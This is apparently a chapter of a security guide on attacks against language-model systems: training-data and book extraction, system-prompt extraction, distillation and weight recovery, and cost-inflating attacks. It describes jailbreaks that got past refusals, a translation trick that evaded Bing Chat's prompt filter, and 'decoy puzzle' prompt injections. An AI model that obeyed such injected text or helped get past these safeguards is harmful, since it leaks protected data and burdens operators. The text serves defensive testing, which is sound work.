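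Each training passage changes the weights slightly, usually in a way that makes that passage more likely. Other passages then change them again. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) measured how closely a passage's own influence on the weights matched what the model needed to predict it, with 1 as a perfect match. Memorised passages averaged about 0.25 to 0.4 through most of training, and comparison passages about 0.18. For some of the memorised passages, the rest of the data pushed the weights in the opposite direction, so training kept partly overwriting what the model had stored. Repetition probably helps a passage stay memorised because each new copy renews its influence.

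Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation grows log-linearly with model size and with the number of copies of a passage, so each tenfold increase in either adds a roughly constant number of percentage points to the share of text they could extract. They also extracted more when they prompted the models with longer stretches of the original text. In other model families, the result for size held, but the effect of repetition was less regular because of quirks in the training data. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found that adding more training data reduced memorisation in small test models.

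These averages are a poor guide to any one text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Lemley, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that even the largest models tested had not memorised most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few, including *1984*, almost entirely. In the support assistant, the text most at risk of extraction is probably a harmless standard reply that staff pasted into thousands of conversations. A customer who gave the same account number in 20 emails is more exposed than one who wrote once, and an attacker who can poison the fine-tuning data can increase the risk for either.

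It is less clear how much the timing of fine-tuning matters. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models are more likely to memorise text they see late in training, but leaves open whether this applies to training after the first, general stage.

### What refusal training leaves in place

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens of a known text (a token is a word or part of a word) and checking whether it produces the next 50. This seldom works on chatbots, because their developers have trained them to answer messages instead of continuing them. A chatbot may therefore not reproduce a text in this test even though its weights still hold it.

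Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted memorised text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever, a request that can also burden the service. After several hundred repetitions, the model began producing other text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied directly from the training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the attack, the method made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

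Soon after the paper came out, users who tried the request reported seeing a warning that it might break OpenAI's rules. But blocking a request does not remove memorised text from the model's weights. Cooper recounts that Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr described another way to extract it in 2024. Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, and the altered model produced passages from *New York Times* articles that it had memorised in earlier training.

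*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that refusal training hides memorised text. The researchers gave models plot summaries of passages from novels and asked them to write the passages in full. GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After the researchers fine-tuned three commercial models on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text from other authors' books, including a passage of more than 460 words. Those books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models must have learned the passages earlier.

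The paper also compares three versions of Llama 3.1 405B by the share of a book they could reproduce. The original model scored up to 92.0 percent. Meta's chatbot version scored between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning it on Murakami brought it back up to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. These shares are probably too high. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but objects that the score also counts matches of only five words, which may be coincidences or come from the summary in the prompt. In one test, fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer-generated stories raised its score on *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 percent, yet its longest copied passage stayed at 18 words.

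Whether a model's weights contain copies of its training text is also a legal question. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. A German court has since ruled against the company in a case over song lyrics, finding that text memorised in a model can be an infringing copy regardless of what the model outputs. OpenAI has appealed.

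### Extracting books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from commercial models without fine-tuning them. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on thirteen books, eleven of which were still in copyright in the United States.

The researchers began by giving each model the opening words of a book and asking it to continue. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak that resends the request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its spelling and layout. They counted the attempt as successful if the answer contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60 percent of the text that came next in the opening.

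If that worked, the researchers kept asking the model to continue until it refused, reached an ending or used up its allowance of requests. They supplied no more of the book, so any further text from it had to come from the model. They then calculated the near-verbatim recall:

Recall = words in long matching passages / words in the whole book

The researchers counted a passage only if it had at least 100 matching words, apart from small gaps, and came in the same order as in the book. This excludes some text that the model did memorise, but it makes chance matches very unlikely. The table gives recall as a percentage for one run of each model on each book. A dash means the researchers did not reach the repeated requests or did not try them.

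| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | – | 9.4 | 14.8 |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 3.9 | 74.0 | 69.0 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
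| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The table uses the paper's detailed results. For the first Harry Potter book, the abstract gives slightly higher figures: 95.8 percent for Claude, 76.8 for Gemini, 70.3 for Grok and 4.0 for GPT-4.1. The table omits the thirteenth book, *The Duchess War*, because all four models failed to continue its opening. They also failed on a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in their training data. That failure supports the view that the models were recalling the other books, but it also means that the researchers never applied their recall measure to a long text about a book the model could not have seen.

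Most of the figures are low, but a small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok is about 3,700 words. A company testing for leaked customer data would need a different measure, since an address is far shorter than 100 words.

The costs varied widely, as the runs on the first Harry Potter book show:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
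|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 258 | 5,179 | None | None |
| Requests to continue | 480 | 31 | 171 | 52 |
| Cost of those requests | $119.97 | $1.37 | $2.44 | $8.16 |
| Longest matching passage, in words | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |

The jailbreak attempts added little to the cost. There is little reason to pay $120 for an imperfect copy of a novel that costs far less in a shop, and Cooper makes a similar point about claims that extraction could replace book sales. The price comparison is less reassuring for the support assistant, because an attacker can't simply buy the customers' complaints instead.

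Ahmed and colleagues told all four developers about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. They report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message, and they mention no reply from xAI. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, though the paper does not say whether the disclosure contributed to this. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

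### What the jailbreak contributed

Claude refused the plain request, so this procedure would have recovered nothing from it without a jailbreak. With one, the procedure recovered 92.3 percent of the first Harry Potter book, a gain of 92.3 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the gain on the same book was 3.9 points. The procedure worked on Gemini and Grok without a jailbreak, and adding one might or might not have recovered more text.

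These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings for each model to get as much text as they could. They explicitly reject comparisons of overall risk. They tuned Gemini's settings on the first Harry Potter book, which may partly explain why its result there is so much higher than on the other books. Gemini's 74 percent required no jailbreak at the start, but the researchers did have to get around a filter that sometimes returned empty answers, which they did by changing the settings and the wording of their requests.

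Jailbreaking Claude took six attempts for each book, but its recall was 95.5 percent for *1984* and 2.0 percent for *Beloved*. Since the number of attempts was the same, the difference probably comes from how much of each book the model had memorised. A tester who reported only the jailbreak's success rate would give the two books the same score.

Another explanation for GPT-4.1's low figures is that it usually refused to continue after the first chapter, which ended the run. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and repeated refused requests, they recovered more text, partly because the same request could fail several times and then succeed. This method also gave the model the first sentence of every chapter, so it suits an attacker who already has part of the text. Still, it shows that refusals can make recall look low when the model has memorised much more.

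How much text testers can extract can also depend on how they reach the model. In an early trial, the researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through ChatGPT's website, but could not do so reliably through the programming interface. A company that tests only the programming interface could therefore underestimate what its users can extract.

For the support assistant, testers could fine-tune a copy on invented complaints and then ask for those complaints with and without a jailbreak. If only the jailbroken requests reveal the complaints, stronger refusals would reduce the leak, but the complaints would still be in the weights. Removing them would require taking them out of the fine-tuning data and training the model again.

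### Recovering a system prompt

A system prompt is easier to extract than training data, because the model only has to repeat text already in its context. *Just Ask* (2026), which used AI coding agents to extract system prompts, reports that the first attempt succeeded on 85 percent of the models tested.

Filters may not do much to prevent extraction. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes an attack on Bing Chat, which had been instructed not to discuss its prompt. A request for the prompt failed in English, probably because a filter blocked answers that contained its exact words. The request succeeded when the researchers used translation as the support attack, asking for the prompt translated into Japanese and then translating the answer back.

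Models can also invent a plausible system prompt, so testers have to check what they recover, ideally against the original. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the version that *Just Ask* recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning. This score can be high even when the wording differs, so it does not mean that 89 percent of the text was correct. For Claude Code, the researchers compared their results with prompts that someone had extracted from the software package.

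Outsiders who don't have the original prompt can check an extracted copy by extracting it again with different methods and comparing the results. In the Bing Chat test, translations through several languages produced exactly the same prompt. It differed from a version posted earlier, but an update could explain that. Agreement is good evidence when the text includes odd details, such as an unusual product name, and weaker evidence when it contains only the rules one would expect of any assistant. *Just Ask* also points out that its recovered prompts have the usual structure of system prompts, but an invented prompt could have that structure too.

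A simpler option for a company testing its own assistant is to put a canary in the test copy's system prompt and look for it in the answers. If the model translates or paraphrases the prompt, the testers can compare the answer with the original by hand.

Because system prompts are easy to extract, many developers advise against putting secrets in them. OWASP gives the same advice in its list of risks for applications built on language models, and also advises against relying on system prompts for security. Access keys should be kept in software that the model cannot read, and the application should enforce rules such as refund limits.

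A leaked prompt can do harm even if it contains no secrets. Some companies' products consist largely of a carefully written prompt and a rented model, so a competitor with the prompt could copy much of the work. A leaked prompt can also help with a later attack. If the support assistant's prompt names the mail tool and explains when to use it, an attacker can write an email that looks like a normal request for that tool. Testers can measure how much the prompt helps by attempting the contract theft with and without it.

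### Three findings to keep apart

Reports of a successful extraction often merge three findings: that a safeguard failed, that protected text came out, and that the text was confidential. Protected text here means anything the system should not reproduce, whether for reasons of copyright, privacy or business. Each finding can occur without the others:

| Result | Did a safeguard fail? | Did protected text come out? | Was it confidential? |
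|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbroken GPT-4.1 continues *A Game of Thrones*, mostly in its own words | Yes | Very little | No |
| A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduces *The Great Gatsby* | Yes | No, the US copyright has expired | No |
| Grok 3 reproduces *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* on request | It never refused | Yes | No |
| The jailbroken support assistant invents a customer's phone number | Yes | No | No |
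| The support assistant repeats a real customer's complaint to a stranger who simply asks | It never refused | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the most serious, although it involves no jailbreak. A team that counted only successful jailbreaks would leave it out but include the invented phone number.

To show that a safeguard failed, testers need a record of the model refusing the plain request and then complying with the altered one. They must separately compare the answer with the original to show that protected text came out. In the first row, for example, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the book's characters and events that a reader could easily mistake for the real text.

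Confidentiality depends on facts outside the model, such as whether the text was already public and whether the person who received it had a right to see it. For example, a customer may have posted the same complaint on a review site. Matches between model output and text on the internet are not unusual. heise online's *Autocomplete* cites an ETH Zurich study in which up to 15 percent of the output of several companies' models matched web text.

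The company can fix a failed safeguard by changing the filter or the refusal training, but removing memorised text may require new training data and a new model. If a real customer's confidential complaint has reached a stranger, the company may also have to tell the customer, even after fixing the model.

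## Copying a model through its answers

A competitor of the company might want the fine-tuned model rather than the customers' complaints. Without breaking into the server that holds the weights, it can send the support assistant thousands of ordinary questions, save the answers, and train its own model on the pairs. The new model learns to answer much as the assistant would, so the competitor benefits from fine-tuning that the company paid for. This is called model extraction, though developers usually use the term "distillation" for training one language model on another's answers.

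Distillation also has ordinary uses. In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Toner (2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster and cheaper option. Academic researchers often distil commercial models too. The dispute is about distilling a model without its owner's permission.

Security specialists disagree on whether extraction violates one of the three security goals. In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group describes extraction as intellectual property theft but says it does not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services. Kiribuchi and colleagues class it under confidentiality and match it to an exfiltration entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Google was writing about the risk to average users, whose data usually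 aren't taken when someone copies a model. The company that owns the model has reason to keep it secret, but a test plan based on Google's wording would leave extraction out.

### Accuracy and fidelity

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims an attacker can have. A copy has high accuracy if it does the task well, and high fidelity if it gives the same output as the original, even when the original is wrong.

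Suppose the support assistant labels incoming emails as urgent or not urgent, and labels 90 of 100 test emails correctly. A competitor trains two copies:

| | Correct labels | Original's errors repeated | New errors | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| Copy B | 88 | 10 | 2 | 88% | 98% |

Copy A is as accurate as the original but makes its mistakes on different emails, so their answers differ on 20 emails. Copy B is slightly less accurate, but it repeats all ten of the original's errors, and its answers differ from the original's on only two emails. A competitor who wants to sell a similar service would prefer copy A, while copy B is more useful to an attacker who wants to know which urgent complaints the assistant will overlook.

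Fidelity is harder to measure when the output is a written reply, because a model may answer the same question in different words each time. Testers could ask the original each question twice and judge how often its two replies agree in substance. That rate is roughly the highest agreement with the original that a copy can be expected to reach.

### Recovering part of the weights

A distilled copy behaves like the original but has different weights. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could also recover some of the original weights from commercial models.

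A language model chooses each token by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 of them. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, called the hidden state, using a fixed table of weights W:

scores = W × hidden state

If the hidden state contained only two numbers, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of W. An attacker who had seen two different lists could build any third list out of them. With 2,048 numbers, the attacker would need 2,048 lists. An attacker can therefore find the length of the hidden state by collecting lists until new ones can be built from those already collected. The length is a clue to the size of the whole model. The attacker can also calculate W from the same lists, except for an unknown transformation that mixes its columns.

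OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By raising a few tokens at a time, the researchers could bring every token into the top five and reconstruct the full list of scores. The table shows what this cost for five OpenAI models available in January 2024.

| Model | Length of hidden state | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering W |
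|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the tests and confirmed that all five lengths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish two of them. One passage in the paper says that the researchers recovered W from all five models, but according to the detailed results, they did not attempt this on the last three in order to protect the weights.

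OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this, such as refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities. The attack still worked when only the probabilities were hidden, though the researchers' most efficient method then needed 3.7 queries for each score instead of 0.25.

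W is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies theoretically whether an efficient algorithm could copy certain simpler kinds of language model through queries. Carlini and colleagues' attack should fail against the support assistant unless another interface lets customers adjust the scores.

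### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Attackers can copy a commercial model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, without recovering any weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

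Later accusations involved larger numbers. Lawfare describes a letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed distillation as one of seven kinds of harmful activity. The table gives some of its figures as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The values in the last column were calculated by division.

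| Developer and activity | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, total | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |
| Moonshot AI, total | May to July | Over 23 million | – | – |
| Moonshot AI, customers' requests sent on to Claude | 10 days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| DeepSeek, total | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – | – |
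| Zhipu, total | June to July | Over 3.4 million | – | – |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |

The account figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The June letter reported more than 25,000 accounts but far fewer exchanges than the later count, which covers a partly overlapping period. Anthropic may have counted different sets of accounts, so 43,000 exchanges per account is only a rough estimate.

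Attackers in several campaigns tried to obtain the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Some models work through a problem in writing before they reply, and developers often show users only a summary of that text. The full text is valuable for training because it contains the steps that led to the answer. According to Infobae, Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning first by adding the same instruction to every request. Google found more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

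In these blended attacks, the attacker gets around the protection on the model's reasoning (the support attack) and trains another model on the output (the main attack). A tester could measure how much the support attack helps by training one copy on the answers alone and another on the answers with the reasoning, then comparing the two.

Distillation can also expose other people's data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers, believing they came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (Exame, 2026) reports that some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments. If the allegation is true, those customers' messages reached a company they had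 not chosen. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

### How the developers noticed

A single request in a distillation campaign can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company became suspicious because variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

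Other evidence helped Anthropic link the accounts to particular developers. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times. Details attached to the requests from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Exame reports that Alibaba's accounts all used the same fixed prompt to extract reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to treat them as one operation.

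A limit on each account would have caught some of this activity, but probably not all. The accounts that forwarded requests from Moonshot's customers averaged fewer than six requests a day, which is no more than a genuine customer might send. Those requests also came from real people, so they would have varied as normal traffic does. To notice such a campaign, a company has to compare accounts with one another.

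Outsiders cannot check most of these findings because Anthropic has described the evidence only in general terms and has not published the network addresses, payment details or request records. The number of exchanges does not show how much the other developers' models improved, and Anthropic's February post contains no measurement to support its claim that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for US limits on chip exports to China.

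Others have accused some of the same firms. Mahmood's written testimony to a House committee describes a February memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation. In September, three US agencies issued a joint warning about six companies, five of which were among the seven that Anthropic named. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The warning adds some support to the developers' accusations, though the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own records. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that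 the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

Researchers could look for independent evidence of copying by comparing the models' mistakes. Unusual errors shared only by the original and the suspected copy are better evidence than good performance on the same tasks. They would still not prove a secret campaign, because a developer can pick up another model's answers from the public internet.

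### Breach of contract or theft

Replies from the Chinese side have mostly addressed distillation in general and the accusers' motives. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published an article on the June letter. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic's September report later named SenseTime and six other companies.

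In an April memo, the White House similarly accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reports.

Even if the companies did everything Anthropic alleges, it might not legally be theft. Google calls distillation without permission both intellectual property theft and a violation of its terms of service, but these are separate claims. Someone who violates the terms has broken a contract, and the developer can close the account or sue. To show theft, the developer would probably have to prove that the customer took something the law protects as property, such as a trade secret. That could be difficult if the customer paid for the answers and never saw the weights. The use of fake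 identities might support other claims, such as fraud. Neither Google nor Anthropic cites a court ruling on the question in its account of the attacks.

Some critics also consider the complaint hypocritical. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* notes that Anthropic trained its own models on copyrighted works. A US court accepted this as fair use, but the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. This criticism is more about fairness than about whether distillation is lawful.

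Clear terms would make it easier for the company with the support assistant to act against a competitor, but would not stop the copying. They might not apply to someone who only sends emails and has never opened an account.

### Using a copy to prepare other attacks

Copying a model can also be a support attack, because the attacker can use the copy to prepare attacks on the real system. An attacker who experiments on the real system has to send it a message for every attempt, and the company may notice the failures. The company can't see experiments on a copy, and the attacker can also read the copy's weights.

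*Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) summarises a well-known version of this attack by Papernot and colleagues. The attacker starts with a small set of pictures similar to those the target was trained on, has the target label them, and trains a substitute on the results. The attacker then uses the substitute to create new pictures close to the boundary between two categories, where the target's answers reveal most about how it classifies. After several rounds, the attacker uses the substitute's weights to alter pictures slightly so that the substitute misclassifies them. The target also misclassifies many of these pictures.

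The same approach could work against the support assistant. An attacker might try 1,000 versions of a hostile email on a copy and send the company only the most successful one. A limit on failed attempts would then offer little protection. However, the copy might respond differently to hostile instructions, because it would have learned from the assistant's replies to ordinary customers. Testers can measure this by developing attacks on a copy and counting how many work on the original. For a fair comparison, they should let a second team, which has no copy, send the original the same number of messages.

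Khaled and colleagues say that extraction also makes membership inference easier. An attacker could use a copy to plan the test, for example by finding small changes to a picture that are likely to alter the original's answer. This would help when combining membership inference with adversarial noise, which otherwise takes many queries per picture. The final measurement should still come from the original, because the copy was not trained on the private records and may contain little information about them.

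### When hardening a model makes it easier to copy

Developers often protect image classifiers from altered pictures through adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled examples of such pictures to the training data. Khaled and colleagues tested whether adversarial training affects model extraction.

The researchers trained a classifier to read house numbers in street photographs, then trained eight hardened versions using two methods, each at four strengths of alteration. To copy each model, they sent it unrelated pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trained a different type of network on the probabilities it returned. They used no knowledge of the original's design or training data. The table compares the ordinary model with one of the hardened versions. Each cell gives the copy's accuracy and then its fidelity, in percent.

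| Original | Original's accuracy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 57.2 / 57.5 | 71.7 / 72.0 | 84.3 / 84.8 |
| Adversarial training | 96.5 | 65.4 / 65.8 | 76.3 / 76.8 | 85.7 / 86.3 |

The hardened model was easier to copy than the ordinary model, especially with few queries. Its copy was better in 23 of 24 cases, which covered eight hardened versions and three query limits. The original models were almost equally accurate, so accuracy does not explain the difference. Khaled and colleagues point out that adversarial training changes the boundaries between categories and the probabilities a model returns, which may give an attacker more information per query.

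Accuracy and fidelity are almost the same in every cell because the original models were correct about 96 percent of the time. They can differ much more when the original makes many mistakes, as in the urgent emails example.

The paper's headline figure is a copy up to 1.2 times as good, but the largest ratio in these results is 1.14. The table may also contain an error, because two models hardened by different methods have identical scores, to two decimal places, at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries. The results include no margins of error, so a difference of one or two points at 50,000 queries is weak evidence. The gain of about eight points at 15,000 is more convincing.

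Copies of hardened models also resisted altered pictures better than copies of the ordinary model, so a competitor would get some of the protection without having to harden a model itself. Khaled and colleagues also cite earlier work that found adversarially trained models more vulnerable to membership inference.

These experiments used image classifiers, and refusal training for a language model works differently. The results still give testers a reason to repeat the extraction and membership tests after a developer fixes an integrity problem, because the fix may have weakened confidentiality.

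### Measuring an extraction attack

An extraction test measures how closely the copy matches the original for a given number of queries, what those queries cost, and whether anyone notices. The model supplier's written permission should cover training a copy, which may violate the supplier's terms even when the company is testing its own assistant. The testers should delete the copy and the collected answers afterwards, as Carlini and colleagues did with their data.

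Fidelity does not rise at a steady rate, so testers should measure it at several query limits. In the house-number experiment, the copy of the ordinary model gained about 14.5 points of fidelity between 15,000 and 25,000 queries, but only about 13 points over the next 25,000. A single average of fidelity per query would not show this slowdown.

The testers also need to measure how often the model they train as the copy agrees with the support assistant before the attack. A freely available model may already agree on most questions, since many companies give similar advice about lost passwords. If it agrees on 70 percent of the test questions before training and 82 percent afterwards, the attack has raised agreement by 12 percentage points. Questions about the company's own rules would show more clearly what the copy learned from the assistant.

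Copying a model takes accounts and time as well as money. Someone who buys access to a model pays for every answer, but the support assistant is free to its customers, so the company would pay for most of the attack. The extra questions might also slow the service for everyone else. The testers should record the accounts, time and money the attacker uses, along with what the company spends and how much the service slows.

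To test the monitoring, the testers should spread the questions across several accounts and send them at a realistic pace, without warning the staff who watch the traffic. Khaled and colleagues describe systems that look for unusual patterns in a user's queries, or that train a substitute model on those queries to estimate how much the user has learned. They report that such systems miss some attacks and often need a lot of computing power. The company should also run any detector on normal traffic, because a business customer with hundreds of similar orders could look like someone copying the model.

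The testers should note how good the copy was when the first alarm sounded. Suppose the company blocks the accounts after 40,000 questions, but the copy had nearly reached its full fidelity after 15,000. The competitor would keep a working copy even though the monitoring detected the attack.

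## Attacks that slow or stop the system

An attacker needs thousands of questions to copy the support assistant, but may need far fewer to run up the bill or keep the assistant from helping customers, because the amount of computation a language model uses for a request depends on the request's content.

### Why some requests cost more than others

A language model runs once for each token it generates, so a reply of 2,000 tokens takes roughly ten times as much work as one of 200. With a reasoning model, the company also pays for the reasoning the model writes, even if nobody sees it. Tool calls add more work, because after each one the model runs again and rereads the conversation so far, including the results of earlier calls.

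Suppose the company pays $2 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it generates. These prices and all the figures in the table are invented.

| Email (invented figures) | Tokens read | Tokens generated | Cost | Multiple of normal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complaint | 3,000 | 500 | $0.011 | 1 |
| The same, plus 100 tokens that set a long puzzle | 3,100 | 20,500 | $0.211 | 19 |
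| The same, plus 100 tokens that lead to 20 extra searches | 275,100 | 2,500 | $0.575 | 52 |

In the last row, the model runs 21 times, and each search adds 1,000 tokens to the input of every later run. A thousand such emails would cost the company $575 and the sender almost nothing.

*Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) distinguishes resource exhaustion, which makes a service slow or unusable for legitimate users, from denial of wallet, which damages the operator's finances. If the operator has set a spending limit, denial of wallet can also make the service unusable, because the assistant stops answering once the limit is reached.

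Customers have little reason to notice this kind of attack. Kumar, Roh and colleagues point out in *OverThink* (2025) that many applications are free or charge a flat fee, so the operator absorbs the extra cost. They add that model developers often hide the reasoning text, partly to prevent others from copying the model through distillation. Hiding this text can make it harder for a company to find out why its bill has risen.

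### From sponge examples to decoy puzzles

In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a paper on "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. Some systems save work by skipping zeros in the network's internal calculations, so an attacker using images looks for one that produces few zeros.

*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two ways to find such a picture. A genetic algorithm starts with random images and evolves them over many rounds, which works even if the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. The other method uses the model's weights to calculate how to change the image, so the attacker needs full access to the model.

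According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the original sponge attack raised energy use and delay about 30-fold on language models whose internals the attackers could see. A single input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Later researchers got a similar effect by poisoning part of the training data so that the network does more work when in use.

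Kumar and colleagues adapted the idea to reasoning models. The attacker hides a puzzle in a web page or document that the model will read while answering someone else's question, and gives the model a plausible reason to solve it. The model spends thousands of tokens on the puzzle and then answers the user's question as usual. This is a combined attack in which an indirect prompt injection supports an attack on availability.

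Easier puzzles can slow a model more than harder ones. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues think models reason longest when a task has many small steps they can check, because they keep going back to correct themselves.

With OpenAI's o1, the attack raised the average reasoning length from 570 to 7,150 tokens on one set of factual questions, and from 160 to 7,440 on another. These are 13-fold and 46-fold increases, but the attack added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases. The second ratio is larger because those questions normally need less reasoning. Accuracy held up in most tests, but Claude 3.7's score on a set of murder mysteries fell from 80 to 66 percent.

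In tests on coding agents, the attack raised reasoning by up to 12.7 times in the detailed results, although the figure in the abstract is 17. Claude Code's reasoning rose 2.8-fold and its other output rose 4.2-fold, so counting only reasoning would have understated the damage. Kumar and colleagues observed agents writing extra files to solve the puzzle. All the finished programs still passed their tests.

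A 2026 revision of the paper adds newer models. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5 about 3,900. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but a newer model may also reason longer about ordinary questions.

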